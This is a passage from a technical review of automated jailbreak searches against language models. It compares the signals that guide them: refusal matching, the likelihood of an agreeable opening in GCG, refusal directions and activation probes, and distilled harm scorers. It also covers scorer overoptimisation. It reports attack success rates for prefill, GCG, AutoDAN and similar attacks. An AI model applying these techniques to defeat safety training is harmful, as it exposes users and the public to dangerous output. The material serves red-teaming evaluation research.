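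Zhu and colleagues call the standard objective misspecified, because a low loss does not mean the tester gets what they want. Runs that ended with lower losses had fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic responses, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. When Zhu and colleagues forced the model to start with the agreeable opening, which brings the loss to zero, refusals disappeared but success rates were not much higher than GCG's. A better optimiser can't fix this, because the loss can't go below zero.

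They also call the objective overconstrained, or too rigid. Llama 3 usually begins an answer with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so the search has to work to force an unnatural phrase. Dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the final loss on Llama 3, but success rates stayed the same or rose only slightly. Rigidity alone therefore seems to have been the smaller problem on that model.

Zhu and colleagues solved this by choosing an opening for each request and target model before the search begins. A good opening tends to lead to a harmful response when the model is forced to start with it, and is already fairly likely without an attack. Measuring the first property requires a judge to score 25 responses for each possible opening. In the notation above, they look for an opening with a high h₁, then use the search to raise o.

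| Target model | Success: standard, chosen | Refusals: standard, chosen | Harmful share of non-refusals: standard, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13%, 24% | 72%, 70% | 47%, 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13%, 55% | 46%, 24% | 24%, 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17%, 45% | 48%, 18% | 32%, 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11%, 42% | 4%, 17% | 12%, 51% |

The first two columns of results are from Zhu and colleagues, and the last is the success rate divided by the rate of non-refusal. On Llama 2, refusals hardly changed, so almost all of the gain came from what followed the opening. On Gemma 2, the chosen openings led to almost four times as many successes but also four times as many refusals, so a tester relying on refusal matching would have rejected them.

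The choice of opening also determined whether more search pressure was worthwhile. Letting GCG edit 40 tokens instead of 20 generally lowers the loss, but with the standard opening it changed the success rate by less than four percentage points on each of the three newer models. With the chosen openings, it raised success from 55% to 70% on Llama 3, from 45% to 54% on Llama 3.1 and from 42% to 51% on Gemma 2.

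Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose openings and to score the results, which could have inflated the gains. To check this, they used three other judges to score a version of the attack that writes the whole prompt. On Llama 3, the chosen openings raised the attack's success rate from 14% to 80% when scored by the original judge and from 15% to 84% when scored by StrongREJECT, so the improvement doesn't depend on scoring with the judge that chose the openings.

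### Looser objectives since then

In *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues identify two needless requirements in the standard loss. The model has to use a phrase it would not naturally use and match it down to the formatting of its last tokens. They removed the first requirement by changing the prompt so that the phrase became a natural way to begin, and the second by scoring only the first few tokens. The success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 32% to 85%. On seven other models, the same prompts succeeded 50% of the time on average, up from 18%.

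Removing only the first demand gave 51% on Llama 3 and 45% on the other models. Removing only the second gave 26% and 14%, slightly worse than the original, though results varied enough between runs that this drop may be chance. Most of the improvement on the other models therefore came from making the phrase natural. Since that step changed the prompt as well as the score, the experiment doesn't show how much a better signal would achieve alone.

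Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, replace the fixed phrase with a safety classifier's estimate of whether the response is unsafe. They argue that searching for a fixed phrase misses prompts that would lead to harm through a different opening. *ECHO* points out that most successors to GCG still score signs of agreement, sometimes with a penalty for likely refusals, rather than the harmfulness of the full response.

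The loss can be even less useful on a model that doesn't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, so later words can influence earlier ones. In *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, Neyroud and Corley (2026) applied versions of GCG to one such model, LLaDA. They list ten candidates for a single request, with losses from 24.6 to 117.5. Only one produced harmful content, and its loss of 31.3 was the third worst. In their most successful version of the attack, the share of runs that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end.

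This is weak evidence about diffusion models in general. The experiment used 50 requests and very short searches, and some edits changed the meaning of the request. The loss also varied erratically from one candidate to the next. The recommended way to estimate it takes 128 random samples, each requiring a call to the model, so on LLaDA the signal loses much of the compute savings that made it attractive.

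### Does equal loss mean equal harm?

The loss predicts success well when the target phrase is itself the harmful text. Zou and colleagues tested this by using four optimisation methods to try to make a model output exact harmful strings.

| Method | Vicuna 7B: loss, success | Llama 2 7B: loss, success |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9, 0% | 5.0, 0% |
| PEZ | 2.3, 0% | 4.5, 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5, 25% | 0.9, 3% |
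| GCG | 0.1, 88% | 0.3, 57% |

In both models, a lower loss never came with a lower success rate. But the surrogate (loss) and the true endpoint (success rate) are almost the same thing here. An agreeable opening is only a first step towards harm, and the loss can fully capture an attack's effect on harm only if the remaining steps are equally likely whatever the attack.

For a single attack on a single model, this may be roughly true, since Beyer and colleagues found that the harmful share of non-refusals stayed almost constant on three of four models as GCG ran. Zhu and colleagues found that failures stayed above 80% as the loss fell, but the apparent conflict may stem from differences in method. Beyer and colleagues followed each attack from step to step and used an automated judge that labelled many harmless responses as harmful, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared finished runs and applied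 a strict standard by hand. Under that standard, some of the responses that Beyer and colleagues counted as harmful would probably have been judged incomplete or off topic.

The likelihood of an agreeable opening clearly does not fully capture attack success across target models. With the same attack and the same style of opening, 47% of Llama 2's non-refusals were harmful, compared with 12% of Gemma 2's. A tester who used the loss on the opening to compare the two models would conclude that Gemma 2 was far easier to attack, even though the attack's success rate was slightly lower on Gemma 2 than on Llama 2.

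Larger differences appear in newer models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) forced 23 kinds of opening on recent open models and tested them with 179 harmful requests. They tried five versions of each kind and counted a success only when two automated judges agreed. The loss for a forced phrase is zero by construction, but success rates still varied widely. Averaged over six models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one that named the request on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening on 73.7%. Even with the most effective kind for each model, success ranged from about 32% on Qwen3-Next Thinking to over 90% on several others.

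The differences between phrases show that a loss for one phrase can't be compared with a loss for another. A loss of 0.5 may imply a very different amount of harm for a general phrase than for one that names the request. These differences don't by themselves violate full capture, because each phrase is a separate surrogate.

The relationship can also reverse during a search when the prompts are meant for other models. Zou and colleagues optimised a string against four open models and tested it on others as the search went on. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and success on the other models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and that success began to fall. They suggest that the string had become too closely fitted to the four models. A tester who stopped at the lowest loss would have missed the prompts that worked best on the other models.

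When a model reasons before it answers, a program can't calculate the likelihood of the answer's opening from the prompt alone, because the opening also depends on the reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. The program could score the start of the reasoning instead, but Struppek and colleagues found that several models wrote harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the answer, so this score may not predict whether the answer is harmful.

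Developers can also train a model to refuse even after an agreeable opening. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defence that does this using 86 phrases drawn at random during training. If a model had learned this well, a search could bring the loss almost to zero and the model could still refuse in the next sentence.

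## Signals read from the model's internal activations

Refusal matching and the likelihood of an opening both depend on words that the target model writes or might write. A program with access to the model's weights can instead read its activations to estimate whether the model is about to refuse, or whether the request is harmful. Neither estimate measures whether the response will be harmful, and two experiments from 2026 show how large the difference can be.

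### Refusal directions and harmfulness probes

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal in 13 open chat models. For each model, they did the following:

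1. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the response.
2. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.
3. They did this for every layer and token position, and kept the difference that worked best at stopping refusals when removed and causing them when added.

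The result is the model's refusal direction, r. To measure how strongly a prompt expresses it, a program takes the activation h and calculates the projection

$$s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A high value means that the activation resembles the activations produced by the harmful instructions. When Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. They warn that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

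A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its training labels determine what it measures. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on one model. The refusal probe learned from responses labelled as refusals or non-refusals, and the harmfulness probe from texts labelled as harmful or harmless. They were 89% and 91% accurate on test data, respectively. The researchers then used the model in a system that searches the web and writes reports. When the system wrote up dangerous material, the harmfulness probe classified the material as harmful, but the refusal probe predicted no refusal.

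Attacks also affect the refusal and harmfulness signals differently. In *HARC* (2026), DAN, a role-play prompt, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR did the opposite, and CodeAttack lowered both. Refusal may also involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differed. A search that lowers the signal along one direction may therefore leave others unchanged.

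Reading activations, like computing the likelihood of an opening, takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a response. If the probe reads an early layer, the program can skip the later ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes use far less compute than language-model monitors, but it doesn't count the compute needed to produce the activations because it assumes the model is already running. A red-teaming search has to run the target model on every candidate, at least up to the layer the probe reads, so each candidate takes at least that much compute.

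### A search that lowered the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues also tested one string that gets a small Qwen model to comply with harmful requests. Adding it to those requests lowered the model's activation along the refusal direction almost to the level seen with harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length did not. This suggests that searching for strings that lower this activation could be a shortcut.

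In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) kept GCG's string edits but replaced its loss with the squared projection onto Llama 2 7B's refusal direction. One version measured the projection at a single layer and token, and another averaged it over all layers and tokens. Each search ran for 200 steps to find one string that would work on any request. They then tested the lowest-loss string on new harmful requests. The last column of the table is the HarmBench rate divided by the rate of responses without a refusal phrase.

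| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful by Llama Guard | Harmful by HarmBench | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search lowering the direction at one point | 84% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Search lowering the direction everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the model | 98% | 54% | 62% | 63% |

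The search that lowered the direction everywhere did almost as well as removing the direction outright when measured by refusal matching, but it achieved almost nothing when measured by HarmBench. Refusal matching can fully capture a treatment's effect only if the harmful share of non-refusals is the same under every treatment, and here it is about 1% under one and 63% under another. Refusal matching therefore fails as a surrogate for comparing these methods.

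The division assumes that every harmful response was also free of refusal phrases, which isn't always true but makes little difference here. Only 2% of the responses contained a refusal phrase when the direction was removed, so the true share lies between 61% and 63%. For the search, the true share can't be above about 1%.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of the apparent non-refusals were real. Responses to plain prompts contained none of the listed refusal phrases 39% of the time, yet no responses counted as harmful. A 39% rate is surprisingly high for such a cautious model, so the list probably missed many refusals. But even if missed refusals made up 39 of the 91 points in the search's score, only about 2% of the remaining responses would be harmful.

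Cakar and colleagues don't report how far each string lowered the projection onto the refusal direction, so the table can't show whether the direction itself is a bad signal. Arditi and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They edited Llama 2 7B so that its projection onto the direction was always zero, then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench. It was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and 79.9% without it. The projection was zero both times, so it can't explain the difference. For the 70B version, the rates were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference to a Qwen model about the size of the smaller Llama, so how badly the signal fails depends on the target model.

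The search may have done poorly because the refusal direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Anything that makes a prompt look less like a harmful instruction will lower the signal, including a string of nonsense that obscures the request. By contrast, removing the direction from the model leaves the request readable. Cakar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

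Their experiment was also narrow, using a single model from 2023, one string per method and only 200 search steps. Ordinary GCG scored zero on HarmBench too, so the search may have been too short to produce many harmful responses, whichever signal guided it. The results don't show that the refusal direction is a worse guide than the likelihood of an agreeable opening.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found a smaller gap on newer models. Akar searched for a string that reproduces the activations the model would have if they were pushed directly away from refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, 20 of 22 responses with this string contained no refusal phrase, but only 6 counted as harmful under HarmBench. Pushing the activations directly produced 18 responses without a refusal phrase, 11 of them harmful. The harmful share of non-refusals was therefore about 30% with the string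 and 61% with the direct push, although 22 requests are too few to measure the difference well. With an earlier method that matches only the angle of the activations, all 22 responses lacked refusal phrases, but only one was harmful.

The same search was much better at making Gemma answer in German, succeeding on 87% of prompts, compared with 90% for the direct push. In one set of runs, Akar found no strong difference between the losses for German and for refusal, so a similar match to the intended activations can lead to very different success rates. Doubling the number of search steps helped somewhat, raising the number of harmful responses from 6 to 7 on Gemma and from 9 to 12 on a small Qwen model.

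### Harmful intent and successful attacks

Harmful intent is a property of the request, but whether an attack succeeds also depends on the target model, how it samples its response, and the judge. Researchers often validate internal scores by showing that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, which tests only whether the scores detect intent. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such a score also predicts success.

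To calculate the score, a program inserts three artificial tokens at a fixed place before the user's text. It then measures how heavily the model draws on these tokens (its attention to them) just before it responds. A classifier trained on 2,000 harmful and safe prompts turns these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The place is fixed so that an attack that adds text can't change where the program measures.

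Luo and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in plain form and again inside one of five templates, such as a fictional scenario or a claim to be doing research. Both sets used the same templates, so a template was not itself a sign of harm. Llama 3.1 8B responded to the harmful prompts without the inserted tokens, and Llama Guard 3 judged the responses.

These papers report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the score tends to rank negatives above positives.

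| | Plain | Wrapped in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
| AUROC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for success, among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The templates raised the rate of harmful responses by 22 percentage points, but they also made the requests look safer. The effects that Luo and colleagues report imply that wrapping lowered the average score of the harmful requests by about 0.22 and hardly changed that of the harmless ones. A program that kept whatever raised the score would therefore have discarded the templates.

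An AUROC of 0.220 means that if you pick one successful and one failed wrapped attack at random, the failed one will score higher about 78% of the time. The experiment did not establish why, but a likely reason is that the target model uses similar cues when it refuses, so it most often refuses the requests that are easiest to recognise as harmful.

Luo and colleagues studied a filter that blocks high-scoring prompts. At one threshold, it blocked 31 of the 73 wrapped attacks that would have failed, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. A search that tried the highest-scoring prompts first would therefore find 4 successes in its first 35 attempts, while 35 random attempts would find about 9. At a stricter threshold, the filter let through 33 of the 100 prompts, and 19 of those were successful attacks. A search that tried the lowest-scoring prompts first would therefore find 19 successes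 in its first 33 attempts.

A tester can reverse the score, so that lower is better, when working from a fixed list in which every prompt contains a harmful request. But if the search rewrites prompts, the reversed score could reward it for removing the harmful request, because harmless prompts usually score lower than harmful ones.

The reversal also varies too much between attacks to be reliable. On the same Llama model, the AUROC for success was 0.19 for GCG and 0.20 for AutoDAN, but 0.48 for PAIR. Reversing the score would therefore help a tester choose among GCG prompts but would be almost useless for PAIR. The AUROC was also near chance, at 0.49, when Mistral 7B responded to the wrapped prompts. Mistral had already complied with 68 of the 100 plain requests, so the templates had little room to increase compliance.

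Most of these comparisons are between different requests, but a search has to compare versions of the same request. Luo and colleagues took the 95 requests that had failed in plain form and ranked them by how much the template changed their score. The AUROC for success was 0.421, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score seems better at identifying requests that the model tends to refuse than changes that will get a request past refusal.

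Only 27 of the wrapped prompts succeeded, and 21 of those came from two of the five templates. After adjustment for differences between templates, the AUROC was 0.333, which is still clearly reversed. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, but the unadjusted AUROC was 0.220 with either judge's labels. Four other ways of reading the model's internals gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. Nobody checked the judges' labels by hand.

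### Training the readout on outcomes

Luo and colleagues then trained a new readout (the classifier that turns the internal measurements into a score). They used the same measurements as before but labeled each attack by whether it had succeeded. The new readout had an AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests not seen in training.

When the new readout blocked as many prompts as the original filter, only 4 of the 65 it let through (6.2%) led to harmful responses. The other 23 successes were among the 35 prompts it scored highest, so a search that tried those 35 first would find 23 successes, compared with 4 for the score trained on intent. The measurements had contained this information all along, but the original labels had trained the classifier to predict intent instead. The new labels also took little work, because they required judging only one response to each prompt.

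It is less clear how far this result carries over. The readout's AUROC fell to 0.875 on templates absent from its training data. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied dataset, it was 0.725, even though the researchers had trained the readout from scratch on other prompts from that dataset. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651 on the same 350 prompts, so the activations improved the AUROC by less than 0.08, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.14.

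The first result is also partly due to the templates, since some worked much better than others. Predicting success from each template's success rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. With labels from the second judge, the readout reached 0.883, but Luo and colleagues could no longer tell whether it was predicting the success of individual requests or only recognising the better templates.

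Unfamiliar kinds of attack are harder for probes to judge. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. On attack methods that appeared in the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. They then took the ten most successful methods and tested a probe on each one after leaving it out of the training data. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without specific safety training.

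One of the five models was Llama 3.1 8B, the main target in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The difference in results probably comes from the variety of attacks. The five templates all surround the request with instructions in ordinary English, while the 35 methods also include replacing letters with symbols and filling the prompt with examples. Prentice's rule that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison seems to apply to outcome-trained readouts too.

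A probe can fail on new attacks even if the features it has found affect the model's behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to shift a model's activations while it responded, and the most effective shift nearly doubled the rate of harmful responses. The probes still often failed on new attacks.

A tester could train a readout on outcomes from the kind of attack the search will use, then add new labels as the search moves away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues used their readout only to rank existing prompts, so it may perform worse once a search selects prompts for their high scores.

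### A refusal probe with a judge in the loop

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) used a probe to steer a search, with better results. They modified AutoDAN, which starts with a handwritten jailbreak template and evolves it by swapping words for synonyms. In each round, their program ran the candidates through only part of the target model, and a probe estimated the chance of refusal. The model wrote full responses only to the candidates with the lowest estimates, and a judge decided whether any had succeeded. A person who labelled 100 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 98.

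| What guided the search | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, template only | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Ordinary AutoDAN | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Probe at the first layer | 96% | 93–96% | 28–32% |
| Probe at the tenth layer | 96% | 84–89% | 79–82% |
| Reversed probe, various layers | 90–99% | 89–92% | Not tested |

On the largest model, the tenth-layer probes cut the time per round by 60% to 72%, but also lowered the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the two smaller models, the search did about as well when Collu and colleagues reversed the probe, so that the program favoured the candidates most likely to be refused. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the probe from the success rates on those models. Random synonyms and repeated checks by the judge were apparently enough for the search to succeed.

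The success rate on the largest model depended heavily on which layer the probe read, so the probe must have mattered there. Yet probes at different layers were about equally accurate at classifying prompts, and the best scored above 99%. Accuracy alone would therefore have given a tester little basis for choosing a layer.

These probes were trained on prompts from harmful and harmless datasets, so they came close to measuring intent. The search favoured low scores, which had also worked on the fixed list of wrapped prompts. It also had two protections that the search by Cakar and colleagues lacked. It swapped synonyms in a readable template, which leaves less room to obscure the request, and a judge rejected harmless responses before they could end the search. Collu and colleagues did not test these protections separately. Running the same search with refusal matching as the stopping rule,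 and judging only the final responses, would show how much the result depended on the judge.

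## Small classifiers trained to score harmfulness

A small model can score how harmful the finished response is, which makes its score a much closer proxy for actual harmfulness than refusal phrases, agreeable openings or most activation readouts. The program must still generate every response in full, so this saves only the extra computation a larger judge would need.

### Learning from larger judges

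The usual way to make such a scorer is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of larger ones. *ECHO* describes a search guided by a distilled scorer called HarmSig. Its designers made it in four steps:

1. They used existing attacks to collect 29,744 responses, leaving out requests that closely resembled those in the benchmarks they planned to use.
2. Three larger open models, with 20 to 27 billion parameters each, scored every response for harm. The average, on a scale from 0 to 1, became the label.
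3. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the label, using about 25,000 of the responses.
4. They kept the version that best matched the larger models' ranking of the other 4,460.

On those 4,460 responses, HarmSig's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the labels. At a cut-off of 0.5, its precision was 83% and its recall was 81%. These figures measure agreement with the three larger models, so they can't reveal a mistake that all three make.

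HarmSig scores the response without the request, so it could give a high score to detailed instructions for a crime other than the one requested. *ECHO* limits this problem by keeping its prompts close to the original topic, but HarmSig would be riskier in a search without that restriction.

### What a probability adds to a label

Some programs use an existing safety classifier instead of training a new one. Llama Guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", but it also assigns a probability to each of those words. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses the probability of "unsafe" as its harm score. It subtracts the score of the attacker's message from the score of the response, so the attacker gains little by writing the harmful text itself.

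Suppose two prompts both lead to refusals, and Llama Guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.001 for one and 0.03 for the other. Both get the label "safe", but the probabilities give the search a reason to keep the second prompt. Some programs use the logit instead, which is the same information on a stretched scale:

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two refusals have logits of about −6.9 and −3.5. At the other end, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. The choice of scale doesn't matter to a program that only ranks candidates, but one that averages scores or learns from their size will put much more effort into raising already high scores if it uses logits.

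Neither number measures how bad a response is. A classifier may be almost certain that a mildly harmful answer breaks the rules, and less certain about a much worse answer in unfamiliar wording. HarmSig was trained on graded scores partly so that it would rank similar responses by how much they would help someone do harm.

### The same search with four scores

*ECHO* includes an unusually direct test of proxy signals. The researchers ran the same search four times on 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing only the score that guided it.

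| Score guiding the search | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 1% | 74.0 |
| Share of the request's main words found in the response | 0.099 | 2% | 74.5 |
| Likelihood of an agreeable opening | 0.253 | 8% | 81.9 |
| HarmSig | 0.793 | 59% | 81.8 |

This test is close to a randomised comparison of signals. Most of the evidence on refusal matching and openings comes from comparing attacks that also differ in how they change the prompt and how many tries they get. Here, every request went through all four versions with the same target model, possible edits and budget, so only the score or chance can explain a difference in the results. The test also measures how much judged harm each signal finds, which is what a tester most wants to know, without relying on the full-capture condition.

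Chance can't explain HarmSig's lead. The 95% intervals are about 49% to 68% for HarmSig and 4% to 15% for the opening. When the researchers later repeated the HarmSig search on the same 100 requests, its success rate was 67% instead of 59%, so runs can differ by several points. This leaves some doubt about the order of the three weaker scores on HarmBench, but not about HarmSig's lead.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret because *ECHO* used only "Sure, here is" as the opening. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, general phrases like this led to harm much less often than request-specific ones, so *ECHO* probably tested a weak version of this signal.

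The score also both steered the search and chose the final response, so a search guided by random numbers may have found harmful responses and then submitted a harmless one. Using HarmSig to choose the final response from all four searches would show how much of its advantage came from steering. The choice clearly matters, since across 520 requests to the same model, HarmSig's top choice succeeded on 58%, while at least one of its top 25 succeeded on 78%. Like the likelihood of an opening, HarmSig is better at making a shortlist than at picking the best response, although 25 tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

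The run times suggest that the program generated full responses in all four versions, even though scoring by random numbers or by the likelihood of an opening doesn't require them. HarmSig added only about 8 seconds to a search of up to 1,000 responses. A program designed around the likelihood of an opening could have tried more candidates in the same time, so the test slightly understates how well that signal can perform for a given amount of compute.

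### A check by people, and some limits

Two people labelled HarmSig's top choices for 100 requests to each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, without seeing any automated scores. One person judged 70.5% of the 200 responses harmful and the other 72.5%, compared with 71.0% for the HarmBench classifier. The classifier agreed with the first person on 94.5% of the responses and with the second on 91.5%. Most of HarmSig's top choices were therefore harmful, though nearly three in ten were not. The check did not cover Llama-2-7B or the responses found with the other three scores, so it can't show whether the classifier was equally accurate across the four-way comparison.

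The five target models were all open-weight and released between 2023 and 2025. Prompts found on Llama-2-7B carried over well to the other four, where at least one of the top 25 succeeded on 53% to 55% of requests. They did much worse on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer closed model, where the top prompt succeeded on none of 100 requests and at least one of the top 25 succeeded on only 10%.

StrongREJECT rated GPT-5.4's responses as more harmful than HarmBench did, with a mean score of 0.564 for the best of the 25. The researchers attribute the opposite gap on Gemma 3 to HarmBench counting harmful answers that lack detail. That explanation doesn't work here, and nobody labelled the GPT-5.4 responses by hand. The researchers also didn't run the search on GPT-5.4, so the low success rate shows that old prompts transfer badly, but it doesn't show much about how well HarmSig would guide a new search.

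HarmSig also had the advantage of being trained on responses to attacks, which probably resemble the ones its own search produces. Its training data may include fewer responses like those of a target model that answers dangerous questions with long, safe explanations. Leaving benchmark requests out of the training data doesn't test how well HarmSig scores such responses.

The search also found some kinds of harm much more easily than others. On a separate set of requests to Llama-2-7B, HarmSig's top choice succeeded on 80% of cybercrime requests but only 32% of harassment requests. *ECHO* suggests that harassing text is short and depends on context, so it gives the scorer little detail to reward. A tester using such a search could wrongly conclude that the model is safer in that area. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that when an attacking program can choose its own topics, simply maximising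 a toxicity classifier's score leads it to repeat a few high-scoring kinds of prompt and miss the rest.

### Overoptimisation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a learned score, the main danger is overoptimisation, in which a program keeps raising the score after the true outcome has stopped improving. *ECHO* sent the target model at most 1,000 prompts per request, so its results don't show whether HarmSig would still be a good guide after 100,000 prompts.

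Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Because people could not have supplied enough labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then raised each small model's score as far as they could while recording the large model's score.

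In the simplest version, called best-of-n, a program samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and his co-authors measured search pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the kept responses differ, as a group, from what the model usually writes. For best-of-n, they used the formula

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d as the square root of this number, the true score followed the curve

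$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly further searching lowers it. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β). The researchers chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Responses compared (n) | KL | d | True score |
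|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at about 150 responses, but the small model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d at high optimization pressure. Between 100 and 60,000 responses, the small model's score would therefore rise by about two-thirds while the true score fell by a third.

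#### Why the true score falls

Random error in the score can't explain the fall. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}} \times \text{gain in score}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every increase in the score is real. The search is then less efficient than it looks, but the true score never goes down. Gao and colleagues think that when the true score does fall, it is mainly because the search reaches responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

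A high correlation on ordinary responses gives limited reassurance, because a long search looks for unusual responses, where the correlation is most likely to break down. If HarmSig's correlation of 0.85 held everywhere and the scores were normally distributed, its top choice out of 100 responses would be about 2.1 standard deviations more harmful than average, compared with about 0.5 for response length, which has a correlation of 0.21.

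#### How far a program can push a score

Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers and more training data both raised the peak true score. Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers also calculated that retraining the scorer several times during the search should raise the final true score, because each new version learns from responses the search has only recently reached.

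Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the amount of training data to how far the search should go. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence the search may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

More searching helps until K reaches about log M, after which only more training data can raise the limit. For best-of-n, the useful number of responses therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Only comparisons relevant to the prompt count, though, and their number is hard to know for a harm scorer.

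They tested the part of this formula that depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew very slowly with more data, as predicted, although log M fitted the smallest scorer's results about as well as the square root of log M did. According to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

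KL is an imperfect measure of search pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one search method doesn't apply to another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-n's KL is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely responses, so the true KL can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

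By the same reasoning, a yes-or-no signal limits how much pressure a program can apply. If 10% of responses pass refusal matching, best-of-n can at most pick one of them at random, which gives a KL of at most log 10, or about 2.3. HarmSig's graded scores don't have such a low cap, so a program can use them to search further, but it can also go further past the peak.

These experiments all used ordinary chatbot requests, so the values of α and β for a harm scorer could be very different, but the problem seems general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits training methods that don't use a separate scorer.

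#### Signs of it in red-teaming

Red-teamers have reported scoring errors of the kind that lead to overoptimisation, but they have not measured a full curve. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) checked several classifiers before choosing one to guide its search. AEGIS counted empty responses as successful attacks, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to toxic gibberish from a model defended by Circuit Breaker. A tester might never notice these errors in a set of ordinary responses, but a search that found one could exploit it thousands of times. The search used StrongREJECT, whose scoring formula avoids both errors.

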